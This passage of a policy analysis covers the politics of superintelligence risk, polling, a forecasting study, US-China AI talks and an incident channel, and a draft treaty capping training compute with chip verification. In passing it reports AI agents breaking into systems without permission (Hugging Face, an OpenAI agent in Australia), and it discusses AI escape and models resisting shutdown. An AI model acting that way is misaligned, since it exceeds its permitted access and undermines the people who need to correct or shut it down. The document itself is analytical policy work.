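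Money probably has most influence on politicians who haven't made up their minds, because staying quiet about superintelligence is an easy way to avoid a well-funded opponent. Lobbyists also argue, most often, that restrictions would help China. In 2024 they also argued that nobody had shown advanced AI to be dangerous. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, said that more lawmakers were openly questioning the danger. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the argument that the danger is unproven, but they don't address the one about China.

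### What voters say

Polls find strong support for regulating AI, though most of their questions are easy to agree with because they don't mention trade-offs. In a YouGov survey run with ControlAI, 87 per cent of people in Britain supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before release, and 79 per cent wanted a British AI regulator. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 97 per cent of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules.

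The Future of Life Institute polled Americans about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said developers should either wait until they could prove it safe and controllable or never build it. The institute organised the October 2025 statement, so it had an interest in the result. It would be more useful for a president to know whether people would still want to wait if China might not, or if waiting slowed medical progress.

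Good public polling on superintelligence in China is scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. People who like these products may still fear losing control of superintelligence, but the survey suggests that Xi faces less public hostility to AI than Trump does.

People can also dislike AI without voting on it, and the American midterms gave little sign that fear of losing control decided many votes. MPs told García Martínez that they cared about polls to varying degrees, but contact from constituents is probably more persuasive. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates directly produced five to ten signatures. That is at most one signature per thousand emails, compared with almost one for every two meetings, though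 the emails may have helped to get some of those meetings.

### Can arguments change a sceptic's mind?

Experiments suggest that talking about extinction works better on the public than critics feared. In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different messages about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Messages about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. But participants still worried more about the immediate harms, and their answers to an online survey are weak evidence of how leaders would decide policy.

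There is much less research on politicians. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, zroe1 used the AI model Claude to research the position of every member of Congress, and warns that the results are subjective and noisy. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members described quite different fears, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-made pornography, and a third that an AI might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged an attack immoral. That last fear concerns losing control of AI, but someone who held it might want a more obedient weapon without wanting to slow AI development.

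The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the most careful test of whether sceptics and worried people can persuade each other. Philip Tetlock worked on the study, which took place in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both sides spent weeks reading each other's arguments and trying to identify future evidence that would change their minds.

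Neither group changed its view of AI risk much. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, describes the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. With only 22 participants, we can't infer how everyone would respond, but these people had far more time and patience for the subject than a head of government would.

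One of the most useful pieces of evidence they identified was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would have closed the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point on average. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access without permission, but no public account shows them surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. The incidents of 2026 also did far less harm than the disasters that would have slightly raised the sceptics' estimate.

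The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, for example through a population collapse, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this surprising result, which suggests that many sceptics expect the danger to arrive slowly.

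The sceptics seem to have misjudged how fast AI improves. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave an average chance of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark results that later occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The specialists also underestimated progress, though by less. This doesn't make the superforecasters wrong about extinction, but it does give a leader who relied on their judgment good reason to ask them again.

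ControlAI persuaded nearly half the politicians it briefed, while weeks of debate barely changed the minds of the institute's sceptics. This is probably because most of the politicians had no opinion to defend, and ControlAI asked them only for a signature. Trump has heard the argument and called it a hoax, so he is more like the sceptics than like a British MP hearing about superintelligence for the first time.

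## How far have governments got in coordinating, and what is missing?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and warn each other about AI incidents. According to the American government, they had also agreed that people must take part in major military decisions. Many other countries had signed declarations about the dangers of AI. But no government had agreed to limit how powerful an AI system its companies could build.

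### Summits, institutes and a UN panel

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They listed problems of human control among the possible causes, but committed only to research and further talks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, then formed a network of AI safety institutes to share testing methods.

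Governments soon lost interest in the risk of losing control of AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later concentrated on spreading AI's benefits. The international network of AI safety institutes still exists but has dropped "safety" from its name.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence but makes no rules, and it does not cover military AI. The United States voted against appointing its members. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that talks about the technology "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington has also asked the G20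 group of large economies not to govern AI. While that remains its position, any limits are more likely to come from direct talks with Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was likely to give that decision to a machine anyway, and they announced no way of checking that people would keep control.

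AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Combining AI with trade brings senior people into the talks, but a dispute over tariffs could then delay the work on AI.

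Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Neither names a particular risk. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). He may have been thinking mainly of people who use AI with bad intentions.

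Stan reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. Two months later, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A government also can't warn its rival about something it hasn't noticed, and even OpenAI was slow to notice its agent's break-in in Australia. The American task force's demand that companies report rogue behaviour may therefore matter as much to the channel's success as anything the diplomats write. Officials would still have to be willing to use the channel, and reporting an escape would mean admitting a failure to a rival and perhaps revealing what their country's laboratories were working on.

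In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from its dialogue with China. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to warn each other directly of serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, and described no limit on what either could build.

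### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack.

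VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general call for AI safety and human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

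The two accounts are compatible. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons, and Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately. But if either army later let a machine choose targets, the other government would have no written commitment to cite.

Governments have used the same phrase to mean different things before. After the Beijing summit in May, China and the United States both said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity can help two leaders end a summit on good terms, but it is a poor basis for limits that each has to trust the other to keep.

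The table shows which danger each of these steps mainly addresses.

| Step | Is it in writing? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, and both countries endorsed it | AI risks in general, including loss of control |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Yes | Nuclear war started by a machine |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, in separate accounts | Unspecified risks |
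| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in separate accounts | Accidents and misunderstandings |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Only as something Bessent expected | Dangerous models, which could include loss of control |
| People involved in major military operations, November 2026 | No | Mistaken or unauthorised attacks |

Exchanging testing methods is the step most relevant to loss of control, if the tests check whether a model tries to escape or resist shutdown. The incident channel would be useful after an escape, because one government could use it to tell the other that an AI, not an army, was attacking its networks. The players in RAND's game needed such a channel when they had to decide whether to blame China or a rogue AI.

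The military agreement has less to do with loss of control, since an AI that had escaped would act without a commander's approval. Keeping machines away from weapons would still leave a rogue system with fewer to seize. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An army could then follow the rule while its officers approved whatever the machine recommended.

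### Why two frightened leaders might still race

If Trump and Xi both came to fear loss of control, each would still have to know that the other was afraid, be able to check what the other was doing, and overcome opposition at home before they could act together.

An example shows how much the first of these matters. Imagine an American leader and a Chinese leader who both privately think that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each should pause if the other is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. The American thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the Chinese leader is as frightened as he is. But even a frightened Chinese leader will pause only if he expects the Americans to pause, and the American thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would expect this. Together these put the chance of a Chinese pause at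 42 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the American races. The Chinese leader reasons the same way and races too, although both wanted a joint pause and would have kept to it.

Frightening the two leaders more would help, but so would telling each how frightened the other is. If the American leader became 90 per cent sure that his Chinese counterpart was frightened, his estimate of the chance that China would pause would rise to 54 per cent, and he would pause. He would need no new evidence about superintelligence, although the Chinese leader would need similar reassurance about him.

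A private conversation may not be enough. If Xi told Trump that he was afraid, Trump would know it, but Xi might not know whether Trump believed him. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A joint public statement helps create common knowledge because each leader sees the other commit to the same words. In 2026 the two governments instead published separate accounts and could not agree on a name for the technology.

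Their other statements make it harder for either to believe the other is afraid. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that the country was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". A Chinese official would reasonably conclude that Trump was not worried. Xi has called for human control without giving anything up, so his calls give American officials little reassurance either.

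Sharing evidence might be more convincing than sharing opinions. If American officials showed their Chinese counterparts a test in which an American model resisted being shut down, they would be explaining their worry as well as a testing method. They would also reveal a weakness in an American product, which someone who only wanted to slow China down would probably avoid doing.

Each side needs less trust if it can check the other's compliance. A state that pauses alone loses ground to its rival, but it can limit the loss by racing again if it soon finds out that the rival hasn't paused. In the example, if early detection halved this loss, the required chance of a Chinese pause would fall from 48 per cent to about 32 per cent. The American leader would then pause even though he still put that chance at 42 per cent.

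Domestic opposition is a problem even for leaders who trust each other. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but a successor can cancel it, and Chinese leaders know this. Trump would have to explain to his supporters why he was accepting the kind of international control that his officials call "globalist". Xi doesn't face elections, but he would have to disappoint companies and officials whom he has told to make China a leader in AI. Each leader would need to judge whether the other was able, as well as willing, to keep a promise.

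### What a binding agreement would ask

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt development for as long as safety required, possibly for decades. All four authors work at MIRI and think AI developers are not on course to solve the control problem in time. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries and would be the first members of its governing council.

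The draft has four main parts:

- **Training.** Nobody could train an AI system using more than 10²⁴ operations, or a trillion trillion calculations. Training runs of between a hundredth of that amount and the full amount would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be free of both.
- **Chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
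- **Research.** Governments would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.
- **Enforcement.** Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, disrupt the offending project.

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems, but its limit on training is low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much. Both were available to download in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

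A limit on computing would not be enough without the limit on research. The paper cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could get the same result with a hundredth of the computing. A training run small enough to need no approval could then match one that today would reach the limit for a ban. A single advance can save more than a typical year's progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to a seventh.

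The halt would end when conditions were safe enough. The authors suggest requiring years of success in solving control problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a development project that the whole world could monitor. World leaders could add their own conditions, for instance about unemployment.

### Could anyone check it?

Large-scale training is easier to monitor than most software because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a few suppliers produce. To find chips that companies and governments already own, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, satellite images and other public information, intelligence work, tip-offs and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features built into the chips might do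 some of the monitoring.

A rough calculation shows why small hoards of chips matter. An H100 working at half its top speed can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit. A hidden hoard of 1,000 would reach it in less than two weeks, but would need more than three years for a run 100 times the limit. A modest hoard could therefore exceed the limit quickly without producing a system anywhere near superintelligence, at least until better methods made each chip more useful.

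In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School examined how rival states could check compliance with several possible AI agreements. They were fairly optimistic about verification, but thought governments would have to develop and test some of the tools first. One difficulty is that an inspector must learn what a chip is doing without learning the secrets of the model running on it. Trump's refusal to "open it up" would rule out even a well-designed inspection.

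Research is much harder to monitor than chips. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what they were working on. But one of those people could have an important idea at home, and a government could coach researchers on a secret project before their interviews. The authors would also have inspectors check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Inspectors could then catch someone using a forbidden method, but not someone saving one for later.

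### Objections to the draft treaty

Some people object that China would cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they would let both countries gather their own evidence instead of relying on declarations. This is a sensible answer for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it is less complete for scattered chips and secret research.

A country could also leave the treaty openly. Because the treaty lets existing chips keep running, that country could quickly begin a forbidden training run, giving others little time to stop it. Destroying the chips might give them a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI they already use. The treaty instead keeps the chips and relies on verification and a credible threat of punishment, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to break.

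Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in a couple of years, but they expect the two powers could bring in or hold back almost every other country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If Trump is right that the American lead is a year or more, the United States could pause for somewhat longer than they suggest.

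Civil liberties are another concern, because governments would track researchers and control who can use large numbers of chips. The paper argues that the present course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give between one and ten people enormous power. This may convince someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is impossible or far off would see new surveillance with no benefit.

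The treaty could come too late to work, even if everyone obeyed it. The draft mostly controls training, which is enough only if nobody has yet trained a system that is dangerous merely to run. Once someone has, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. No one has shown that any publicly known model is that dangerous, but OpenAI's agents did their damage without any further training.

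The authors admit that governments don't yet want such a treaty. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. A leader who accepted that figure might well agree, but Trump does not accept it, and a better inspection system would not change his mind.

### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Scher and colleagues would start with measures to build confidence and share information, and work up to the full treaty. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also argues for starting with easier subjects, and told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that results on those can build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chips, so he counts AI among the hard subjects.

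Military talks between the two countries give some reason for doubt. Their officers still meet under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. But the meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A quarrel about Taiwan could just as easily close the AI channel, perhaps when both sides most needed it. The military talks have also stayed narrow, and after 28 years the two navies are still discussing safe encounters rather than limits on their fleets.

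Those talks are worthwhile anyway, because a collision could start a war. Separate talks on military crises continued in Washington in early November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel is also worthwhile, because better communication of that kind could keep an AI accident from turning into a conflict.

Small agreements could also take the place of large ones. A president under pressure after an incident could point to the hotline and say he had dealt with the problem. If the hotline made a race less likely to cause a war, it might even make leaders more willing to race. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of progress towards restraint. A hotline is still worth having, because the danger of war is real whether or not anyone agrees to a halt.

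A small agreement helps more if it creates something a larger one would need. Examples include a shared test for whether a model resists being shut down, because a treaty could later forbid developers from building models that fail it. A joint count of large data centres would also help, as would a definition of a reportable incident that includes an AI escaping inside a company's own laboratory. A promise to keep people involved in military operations would help much less, since a country could honour it and still build a superintelligence.

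Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. There they could agree on what counts as an incident, name the officials who will respond on the channel and publish a single text for both countries. None of that would require Trump to slow American companies down or Xi to let in inspectors, so it would be an easy way to find out whether either government wants more than a hotline.
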